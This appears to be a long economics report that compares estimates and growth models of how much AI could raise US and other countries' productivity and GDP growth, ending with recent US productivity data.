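Anthropic, which sells AI, published the highest of the main estimates in November 2025. *Estimating productivity gains* estimates that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

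Anthropic's researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone, and how long it had taken the person with Claude's help. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without its help, and that its help had cut this by 80 percent. The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET and weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by its occupation's share of US wages. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that AI would not improve.

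Much of the gap between Anthropic's estimate and Acemoglu's comes from the size of the saving on each task. Anthropic's 80 percent time saving makes a task five times as fast, which enters the formula as $\ln 5$, or 1.6. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving enters as 0.3. Anthropic cites controlled trials with savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some in which AI slowed people down. If people saved 34 percent of their time, the average of those four figures, Anthropic's 1.8 points would shrink to about 0.5.

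There are good reasons to expect smaller time savings than Claude estimated. Claude has no record of the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. People also choose tasks they expect Claude to do well, and Anthropic treats these as typical of all such tasks. On the other hand, most of the trials used older models, which may save less time than current ones.

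Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against records of 1,000 real software tasks. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, which is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But this tests only how well Claude can estimate the length of a task without AI, not whether AI saves 80 percent of that time.

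Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January, using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Claude sometimes fails, so the researchers multiplied each task's saving by its success rate. That reduced the gain from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for the conversations and 1.0 for the business records.

They also allowed for weak links, tasks that AI does not speed up but that the rest of the job depends on. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. The researchers calculated the speed-up of a whole job as

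$$S = \left(\sum_i w_i\, a_i^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of working time spent on task $i$, $a_i$ is how many times faster AI makes it, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task can replace another. The original estimate corresponds to an elasticity of one.

Suppose AI makes half of a job five times as fast and doesn't change the other half. The same mix of work then takes 60 percent as long, so the worker gets 1.7 times as much done. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same answer. An elasticity of one gives 2.2 times, because this assumes that doing more of the fast tasks can partly make up for the slow ones. That may be true for a programmer but is hard to believe for a nurse.

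If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 after allowing for failed tasks. If the elasticity is 1.5, meaning tasks replace each other easily, the gain is 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failures.

The results also depend on which tasks count. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Lowering the cutoff to 15 would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points. The researchers chose 200 because it reproduced the company's earlier result, so getting 1.8 points again from a larger sample does not independently confirm that result.

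All of these figures still assume that every firm adopts AI. At the 60 percent adoption rate in the OECD's fast scenario, the range of 1.0 to 1.2 points would fall to 0.6 to 0.7.

### Which countries would reach 3 percent

The main estimates compare as follows.

| | Measures | Tasks exposed | Share automated, or firms adopting | Saving per task | Extra points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
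| Arnon | TFP | 40% | 23%, later more | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.2 at its peak |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
| OECD, US figures | Labour productivity | 10–80%, by sector | 30–60% of firms | 30% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity | 25% | Widespread adoption | Not stated | 1.5, but only 0.4 for GDP |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | Labour productivity | Tasks common in Claude use | 100% | About 80% before failures | 1.0–1.2 |

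The next table converts the TFP estimates into growth rates by multiplying them by 1.5 and adding the result to growth without AI. It assumes that AI does not change hours worked. For the United States, growth without AI is 1.7 percent a year, which is CBO's long-run projection minus the 0.1 percentage points it already includes for AI.

The table uses the OECD's 2026 growth forecast of 0.9 percent for Japan, and its euro area forecast of 1 percent for Germany and Italy. The euro area figure is probably too high for those two countries, which have recently grown more slowly than the area as a whole. Acemoglu, Arnon, Aghion and Bunel, and Anthropic made estimates only for the United States, so their rows assume that AI would add as much to growth in the other countries.

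| Total growth, percent a year | United States | Germany | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Acemoglu | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Arnon, average to 2035 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Goldman Sachs, effect on GDP | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| OECD, slow adoption | 2.1 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | 2.7–2.9 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.1 |
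| OECD, fast adoption | 3.0 | 1.8–2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, before deductions | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, original estimate | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The United States reaches 3 percent in only three rows. One depends on AI spreading through firms as fast as mobile phones did, and the other two are figures that Goldman Sachs and Anthropic later reduced. Germany, Italy and Japan do not reach 3 percent in any row.

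The OECD expects larger gains in the United States partly because more of its output comes from sectors that are highly exposed to AI. Between 50 and 80 percent of tasks are exposed in finance, software, publishing and professional services, compared with about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed sectors produce about a quarter of output in the United States and 23 percent in Britain, but around 15 percent in Germany, Italy and Japan, which rely more on manufacturing or personal services.

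Adoption also differs between countries. Filippucci and colleagues expect German firms to adopt AI about as fast as American ones, so Germany would gain less than the United States mainly because of its mix of industries. Italy and Japan have both a less favourable mix and slower expected adoption. Conversable Economist describes survey evidence that a larger share of workers use AI in the United States than in Europe, and that American users spend more of their working time using it. AI use was also higher in firms and countries with better personnel management, which new software will not quickly change.

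A study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, bases its estimate on recent industry growth instead. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) compared growth in 16 industries across 56 economies from 2022 to 2023. Industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries better prepared for it, with good digital infrastructure and skilled workers. From this they estimate that AI raised growth in advanced economies by an average of 0.6 percentage points more than in the country that gained least. In emerging economies the effect was about a third smaller.

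The 0.6 points cannot go into the tables above because it is a difference between countries, not AI's total contribution. It is also suspiciously large for the first year after ChatGPT's release. Well-prepared countries may have had fast-growing finance and software industries for other reasons. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small in mid-2026. The pattern across countries is more believable than the 0.6-point figure. Gambacorta and colleagues also cite Cerutti and colleagues, who used a global economic model and found that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

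### What the formula leaves out

Most of these estimates assume that AI's abilities stay close to what they were when the research was done. The exposure ratings describe language models from 2023, and several of the trials used models of that generation or older, so the low estimates look out of date. Anthropic's January report cites tests by METR, a research group, that measured the longest software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The limit was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025.

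In a 2026 paper included in the MIT Stone Center's comparison, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues tried to allow for better AI. Their co-author Peter McCrory is also a lead author of Anthropic's report. The paper's three scenarios add 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 percentage points a year to TFP growth until 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of cases, and it cuts costs by 55 percent when they do. If investment kept up, US growth would then be close to 5 percent. The scenarios are not forecasts, but they show that the method does not rule out Clark's bull case.

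With Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, US growth of 3 percent, the bottom of Clark's range, requires AI to be worth using for 63 percent of exposed tasks instead of 50. To reach 5 percent, the top of the range, firms would have to use AI for every exposed task and save 64 percent of the labour cost. Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes that large. If tasks depend on one another, as in Anthropic's example of the teacher, even those savings would not be enough.

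Several omissions make the estimates too low. Arnon leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation, which could matter more than the time saved on existing tasks. The formula also leaves out the gains from firms reorganising around a new technology, which is how electricity eventually raised productivity. The OECD economists add that gains would be larger if AI could also help with manual work through robots.

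Other omissions make the estimates too high. The formula assumes that workers whose tasks disappear will find something equally useful to do. It also leaves out what happens when AI improves only a few industries. Filippucci and colleagues point out that people want only so much accounting or software, however cheap it becomes. Spending then shifts towards services such as care and restaurants, where productivity hardly grows, and this lowers average productivity growth. The time saved on a single task in the trials may not shorten the whole project either. Anthropic mentions a trial in which developers building complete software features saved no time.

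Even a correct estimate would describe a one-time gain, so the boost to growth would end once AI had spread through the economy. Arnon expects AI's lasting effect on TFP growth to be less than 0.04 percentage points a year, all of it from exposed industries taking up a larger share of the economy. Faster adoption brings the gains forward, so the boost also ends sooner. If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, much of the boost could be over by about 2035, the year Clark was asked about. For growth to be 3 percent or more then, AI would have to keep taking on new tasks or make the economy better at inventing things.

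## What growth models say when AI does most work

If AI could do nearly all work, growth could rise far above 5 percent a year, because a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. Whether it would rise that far depends mostly on the work AI cannot do. Some economists expect that work to hold back the rest of the economy, and in their models growth rises slowly over many decades. Others expect AI to take over the remaining work quickly, and in their models growth reaches 20 or 30 percent a year. In most of these models, an economy growing at 3 to 5 percent would not stay at that rate.

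AI could raise growth by helping to make goods and by helping to make ideas (Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*).

### Machines that replace workers

Extra machines normally add less and less because they need workers. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its second oven and almost nothing from its thirtieth. Economists usually write output as

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

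where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A$ is the level of technology and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, about a third. One percent more capital then raises output by only a third of a percent. Machines also wear out, so a country that always invests the same share of its output ends up spending all of it on replacements and on equipping new workers. After that, output per person rises only if technology improves.

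This limit disappears if machines can do the bakers' work too. Each new oven then comes with a robot to run it, and twice as many machines make twice as much bread. In the formula, $\alpha$ rises to one and labour drops out:

$$Y = AK, \qquad \text{growth} = sA - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that a country invests and $\delta$ is the share of its capital that wears out each year. The economy can keep growing at this rate without new inventions or extra workers.

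Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated the move from the first kind of economy to the second. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do harder tasks as computing power grows. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, much as it does now. If they take over every task within 20 years, or within 5, growth settles at 18 percent a year.

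The 18 percent follows almost directly from the numbers that Korinek and Suh chose. Once machines do everything, growth in their model is

$$\frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.1}{2} = 0.18$$

where $\rho$ measures people's impatience and $\eta$ their reluctance to consume less now in order to have more later. Setting $A$ at 0.5 means that a machine produces half its own value every year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from an economy with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so a dollar of capital yields 40 cents a year, and that is with workers helping. Korinek and Suh are therefore assuming that AI and robots will produce more on their own than today's machines produce together with people. If $A$ were 0.24, growth would be 5 percent, and if it were 0.20, growth would be 3 percent.

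Full automation does not guarantee explosive growth, even in a model known for predicting it, because growth also depends on how much people invest. In the model, growth of 18 percent requires people to invest 56 percent of everything they produce, which they do because the returns are so high. Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20 percent. At that rate, investment in Korinek and Suh's model would only replace machines as they wore out, and growth would be zero. With investment of 30 percent, growth would be 5 percent. Investment would probably rise, since nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, who tend to save more than other people, but it would have to almost triple for growth to reach 18 percent.

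The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He separates work that is essential to growth from work that is merely useful. Once AI can do all of the essential work, output grows in line with computing power, and people can keep doing other jobs without slowing growth. The long-run growth rate then depends on how fast the world can add computing power, which again depends on investment and the productivity of machines.

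### AI that produces ideas

AI could also raise growth by speeding up invention, which increases $A$. Economists describe invention with an idea production function. The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by Jones:

$$\dot{A} = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the yearly improvement in technology, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The most important number is $\beta$, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

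Dividing both sides by $A$ shows why $\beta$ matters so much:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{c\,R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

As technology improves, the denominator grows, so research effort must also grow to keep progress at the same rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti take a $\beta$ of 3 and a $\lambda$ of 1 from this work, so technology can grow only a third as fast as research effort in the long run. If the number of researchers grows with the population at 1 percent a year, technology improves by about 0.3 percent a year, close to the 0.3 points of American growth that Jones considers permanent.

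The number of AI systems doing research could grow without population growth. A company could run more copies of a model whenever it bought more chips, and better models would do more research per chip. Higher output would pay for more chips and research, which would improve technology and raise output again. This loop would speed up if research effort grew fast enough to offset $\beta$, and fade otherwise.

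### When growth accelerates without limit

Korinek and Suh derive an exact condition for this. Suppose machines account for a share $\alpha$ of the production of goods and a share $\gamma$ of research. When technology improves by 1 percent, the economy can in time support $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent more capital, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further. Research effort then rises by $\gamma/(1-\alpha)$ percent. Growth keeps accelerating if

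$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

With a $\beta$ of 3 and capital's current share of about a third, the left-hand side cannot exceed 1.5, even if machines do all the research. If machines account for 80 percent of production, they need to do more than 60 percent of research, but at 90 percent of production, 30 percent of research is enough. In their review of the wider literature, Trammell and Korinek also find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

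Once the condition holds, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could do that, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

Some historical evidence supports a loop of this kind. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains that growth accelerates when the inputs a society can accumulate have increasing returns, so that doubling all of them more than doubles output. For most of history, people were one of those inputs, because more food supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it. This possibility gives Open Philanthropy's argument about past accelerations a mechanism, which a growth chart alone does not provide.

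AI research itself might satisfy a similar condition before the whole economy does. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each one-point rise in a capability index built by the research group Epoch AI makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

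In Tadepalli's (2026) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress with fixed computing power and staff accelerated in 49 percent of simulations. For progress to accelerate, AI has to learn a growing share of research tasks and do more work with each unit of computing power. Both matter because many weak models cannot replace a good researcher, and a brilliant model cannot do much research if it is very expensive to run. Tadepalli finds that the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52.

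That would be very important, but it would not necessarily raise GDP by much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could quickly get better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work.

### Weak links

Korinek and Suh's condition makes it fairly easy for machines to compensate for scarce human work, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. Jones and many other economists think the true value is much lower. Their argument goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which, according to Conversable Economist, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would still have exploded if every other part had been twice as good.

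A small example shows how much weak links matter. Let output start at 1, let $b$ be the initial share of costs that goes on tasks AI cannot do, and let $a$ be how many times more productive AI makes everything else. With an elasticity of one half, output becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-b}{a} + b}$$

Suppose $b$ is one half. If AI makes the other tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8 times its starting level. A hundredfold improvement raises it to 1.98 times, and even an infinite one only doubles it. If the doubling takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5 points a year to growth, and if it takes 40 years, about 1.75. The United States would otherwise grow at around 1.7 percent a year, so its growth rate would be a little over 5 percent if the doubling took 20 years and about 3.5 percent if it took 40. Growth then returns to 1.7 percent, because the AI tasks use almost no resources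 by that point and improving them further barely raises output.

Jones and Tonetti derive the general version. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks with a cost share of $1-b$, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{b}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. The table applies this to several shares, with the extra growth over 20 years in brackets.

| Share of costs that AI takes over | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.75 |
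|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times (0.04 points a year) | 1.02 times (0.1) | 1.06 times (0.3) |
| One third (half of all paid work) | 1.2 times (0.9) | 1.5 times (2.0) | 3.4 times (6.3) |
| One half | 1.3 times (1.5) | 2 times (3.5) | 8 times (11) |
| 95% | 3.6 times (6.6) | 20 times (16) | 8,000 times (57) |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, AI that did half of all paid work with infinite productivity would make the economy only about a fifth larger. The gain is small because that work accounts for only a third of the economy's costs, and the other two-thirds would remain.

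To keep American growth at 3 percent for 20 years, AI would have to take over about 22 percent of costs if the elasticity is 0.5, or 45 percent if it is 0.3. Growth of 5 percent would require 47 or 77 percent, respectively. These figures are minimums because they are based on infinitely productive AI, but they exclude the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.

Nobody has measured the elasticity well for the work that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, but this is a broader measure than how easily one task can replace another. The elasticity could also rise over time as firms redesign products and jobs so that they need less of whatever is scarce. For example, shops introduced self-checkout by having customers do part of the cashier's work, rather than by automating all of it.

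### Fast sectors and falling prices

Clark's forecast of uneven growth is easy to put into numbers. Suppose AI-related industries make up 5 percent of output and grow by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1.8 percent. Growth is then

$$0.05 \times 30 + 0.95 \times 1.8 \approx 3.2 \text{ percent}$$

which is inside Clark's range, even though 95 percent of the economy has not changed at all.

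It might not stay there. As the fast industry's prices fall, spending may shift towards the slow ones, the effect the OECD economists warned about. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, whose standard example was a string quartet. A quartet needs as many players as in Mozart's time, but their wages have to keep up with wages in the rest of the economy.

How quickly it sets in depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. The next table assumes the fast sector keeps growing by 30 percent.

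| Elasticity between the sectors | Growth at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 12.5% |

Growth stays at 3.2 percent only if the elasticity is exactly one. If it is below one, most of AI's boost to growth disappears within five to ten years. If it is above one, people spend a rising share of their income on the fast sector, and the whole economy's growth rate gradually rises to match that sector's.

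Computers fit the first row of the table. The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* show that information technology's share of American output has stayed at a few percent since 1985, despite the enormous increase in computing power, because prices fell so fast. AI might be different because it might take over the work of the slow sectors, which computers could not do. Using AI to design better software makes a small industry grow faster, which the table covers, but an AI that can run a care home moves part of the slow economy into the fast one, so the table no longer applies.

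### How fast the simulated economies grow

How fast AI takes over slow work therefore matters as much as the elasticity, and the main simulations differ enormously on it. Most of them build on the model in a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, automation can continue forever without raising the growth rate if machines always take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If AI takes over all the work of making both goods and ideas, growth becomes explosive. The paper's more cautious conclusion, as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), is that growth is limited by the sectors that are hardest to improve, even if AI can replace people in research.

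To estimate how fast automation has progressed, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. On this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

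They call the measurement "heroic" themselves. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines would nearly disappear. Still, it seems plausible that most of the historical gain from better machines came from using them for more tasks.

Their first simulation assumes this history continues. Growth per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually be able to do everything, because the tasks people still do are weak links that limit growth in either case.

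In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth per person starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones has since updated the numbers, and growth in this scenario now reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Since 2020, the American economy has grown much more slowly than in the simulation. AI could still put it on this path, but later than the simulation's dates.

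Jones and Tonetti condense the difference into one number for the strength of the feedback between ideas, investment and automation:

$$F \approx \frac{0.5 + x/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

$x$ is the yearly percentage decline in the share of tasks that people still do, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the initial rate of total growth. If $F$ is above one, growth eventually accelerates without limit. With an elasticity of 0.3, that happens when $x$ exceeds about 1.75. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate is 1.7 for private business and 4 for computers.

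A tiny increase in the pace of automation would thus cross the threshold, but crossing it by a small margin would make little difference for a very long time. Below the threshold, growth per person settles at $Fn/(1-F)$, where $n$ is population growth. Jones and Tonetti's historical value of $F$ is 0.95, which gives 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent. If it grows by 0.3 percent, which is closer to what the United States can expect, the result is 5.7 percent. This long-run rate deserves little weight, because such a modest change in population growth cuts it by about two-thirds.

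*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect some work to need people for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will overtake people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

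That is a very short timeline for robots, and Clark's own doubts about the physical world count against it. But Bayesian Investor is right that the disagreement is about timing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* also concludes that growth accelerates once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, but the optimists expect this to happen decades sooner.

In a newer model, weak links need not prevent an early acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links research across sectors, so that better software helps people design better chips and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.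 Bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result. Capital and labour may be poor substitutes at any given level of automation, but firms that accumulate data and machines keep extending the range of tasks machines can do. Weak links therefore hold growth back only until machines can do those tasks too.

The six-year result is much less certain than the mechanism behind it. It requires AI to do all software research, and measurements by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the feedback loop was still too weak to be explosive in September 2026, though it could become so. Halperin is an author of both papers, so the two findings are probably best read together.

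The highest well-known growth forecast comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model that links spending on chips and AI research to the share of work AI can do. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts for the decade to 2035. Epoch's is the highest, at about 30 percent a year for the whole world rather than for rich countries alone.

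Epoch acknowledges several weaknesses in the model. Some crucial numbers, including how much computing power full automation would take, are based on little evidence. The model assumes a single planner who invests whatever is best for society, whereas real companies compete, hesitate and have trouble raising money. It does not distinguish between mental and physical work, and it leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its timelines too optimistic. But it also ignores AI's contribution to research outside AI, which makes its growth estimates too low. The default settings in such a model are starting points for experiments and should not be treated as forecasts.

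### Energy, materials and experiments

Even if AI could do all human work, growth would still need things that intelligence can't produce, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource of this kind to their model and give it 10 percent of income. Growth in their model then slows and eventually stops, however many machines people build.

Growth can take a long time to stop, though. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that output would first grow several thousandfold, because they assume that machines can replace the fixed resource fairly easily. If each robot needs a certain amount of copper and nothing else will do, the limited supply of copper slows growth much sooner.

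Energy falls between the two cases. Sunlight is limited, but people can build more power stations, so the main constraint is how fast they can build them. An economy growing by 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years. Unless it used less energy for each unit of output, it would have to double its power supply in the same time, which would mean expanding the grid, getting permits and building turbine factories. At 4 percent growth, it would have almost 18 years. Limits on energy and materials are therefore a strong objection to explosive growth but a weak one to growth in Clark's range.

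Experiments are harder to speed up with money. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research may not divide into enough simultaneous tasks to occupy a workforce that suddenly becomes enormous. A shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger problem, so historical data may contain little evidence about this limit. AI research faces a similar constraint because testing a new algorithm takes computing power as well as a good idea. Tadepalli's estimate of even odds does not account for that constraint.

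As research increases, it might also become less ambitious. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI at first encourages firms to combine distant ideas. Past a certain level of automation, rivals overtake each new product so quickly that firms can do better by making small improvements. Growth may still rise because innovations arrive more often, but it can slow if the improvements become small enough.

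### Whether 3 to 5 percent would last

The main simulations lead to very different growth rates.

| Model | Main assumptions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year | About 2%, steady |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | Machines do everything within 5 or 20 years; very high investment | 18%, steady |
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing the past | Strong weak links; automation at its historical pace | 2.5% per person by 2075 |
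| Jones and Tonetti, computers everywhere | Strong weak links; machines improve as fast as computers did | Nearly 10% per person by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Without limit within six years |
| *GATE*, default settings | Computing power automates work; investment is ideal | About 30% by 2035 |

None of these models settles at long-run growth of 3 to 5 percent a year, though they could if their parameters fell within fairly narrow ranges. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, machines would have to produce between 20 and 24 percent of their own value each year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with population growth of 0.3 percent, the feedback strength would have to be between 0.90 and 0.94. Slightly stronger feedback leads to much faster growth, and the economy would in any case take many decades to reach its long-run rate.

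Growth in Clark's range is much easier to reach temporarily than to sustain. If AI takes over work that accounts for half of the economy's costs and then takes over no more, growth can run at 3 to 5 percent for 20 to 40 years before falling back. If AI keeps taking over the remaining work, growth passes through the same range on its way up. In Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, American growth reaches 3 percent only after 2075, assuming population growth of 0.3 percent. In their computer simulation, growth leaves the range within about a decade. Clark's estimate for 2035 falls between the two simulations, where Jones and Tonetti also expect the actual path to fall.

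A few years of 4 percent growth would therefore be weak evidence about later growth. The share of spending that goes to AI-intensive industries would be more informative, since it falls when weak links dominate and rises when AI is replacing slow work. It would also help to know how quickly AI is taking over tasks that people still do, especially physical ones, and how much extra research effort each further improvement in technology requires.

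## What the economic data show so far

US productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the fifteen years before, but not fast enough to bring total economic growth to 3 percent a year. AI probably explains only a small part of the improvement. Building data centres has added a few tenths of a percent to US GDP in total. The gains from using AI also look small so far, although official statistics miss some of them. Growth in the euro area and Japan is too slow for a productivity boom to be under way there.

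### US productivity since 2023

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity as output per hour in nonfarm business, which also excludes government, non-profits and households. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the year it grew by 2.4 percent. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. So far, productivity growth has roughly returned to its long-run average after more than a decade of weak growth.

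Like the GDP figures, productivity figures change a lot after publication. BLS first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent and growth over the year at 2.1 percent, the figure in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Revisions can also lower the figures. American Action Forum's *Productivity and the Fed* puts the rate for the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. BLS must have lowered that figure since, because otherwise 4.9 percent would not be the highest rate since 2020.

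For the US economy to grow by 3 percent a year, productivity across the whole economy would have to grow by about 2.7 percent a year. Business productivity would have to grow faster, because businesses produce only about three-quarters of GDP and statisticians record little productivity growth in the rest. This is partly because they value much of government's output at what it costs to produce. If the rest adds nothing to productivity growth, business productivity would have to grow by 3.6 percent a year (2.7 ÷ 0.75).

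The next table compares these required growth rates with actual growth. Most of the figures come from *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. A second set for the years since 2023 comes from *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan 2026). The required rates for TFP assume, as before, that labour productivity eventually grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP.

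| US business, percent a year | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Since 2023, Li | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Since 2023, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Needed for total growth of 3% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Needed for total growth of 4% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Needed for total growth of 5% | 6.3 | 4.2 |

To support 3 percent annual growth, labour productivity would have to grow about one percentage point faster than it has since 2023, and total factor productivity 1.2 to 1.7 points faster. Productivity growth fell slightly short of the required rates even in the boom years around 2000. Total growth reached 3 percent then because hours worked were growing faster than they are now.

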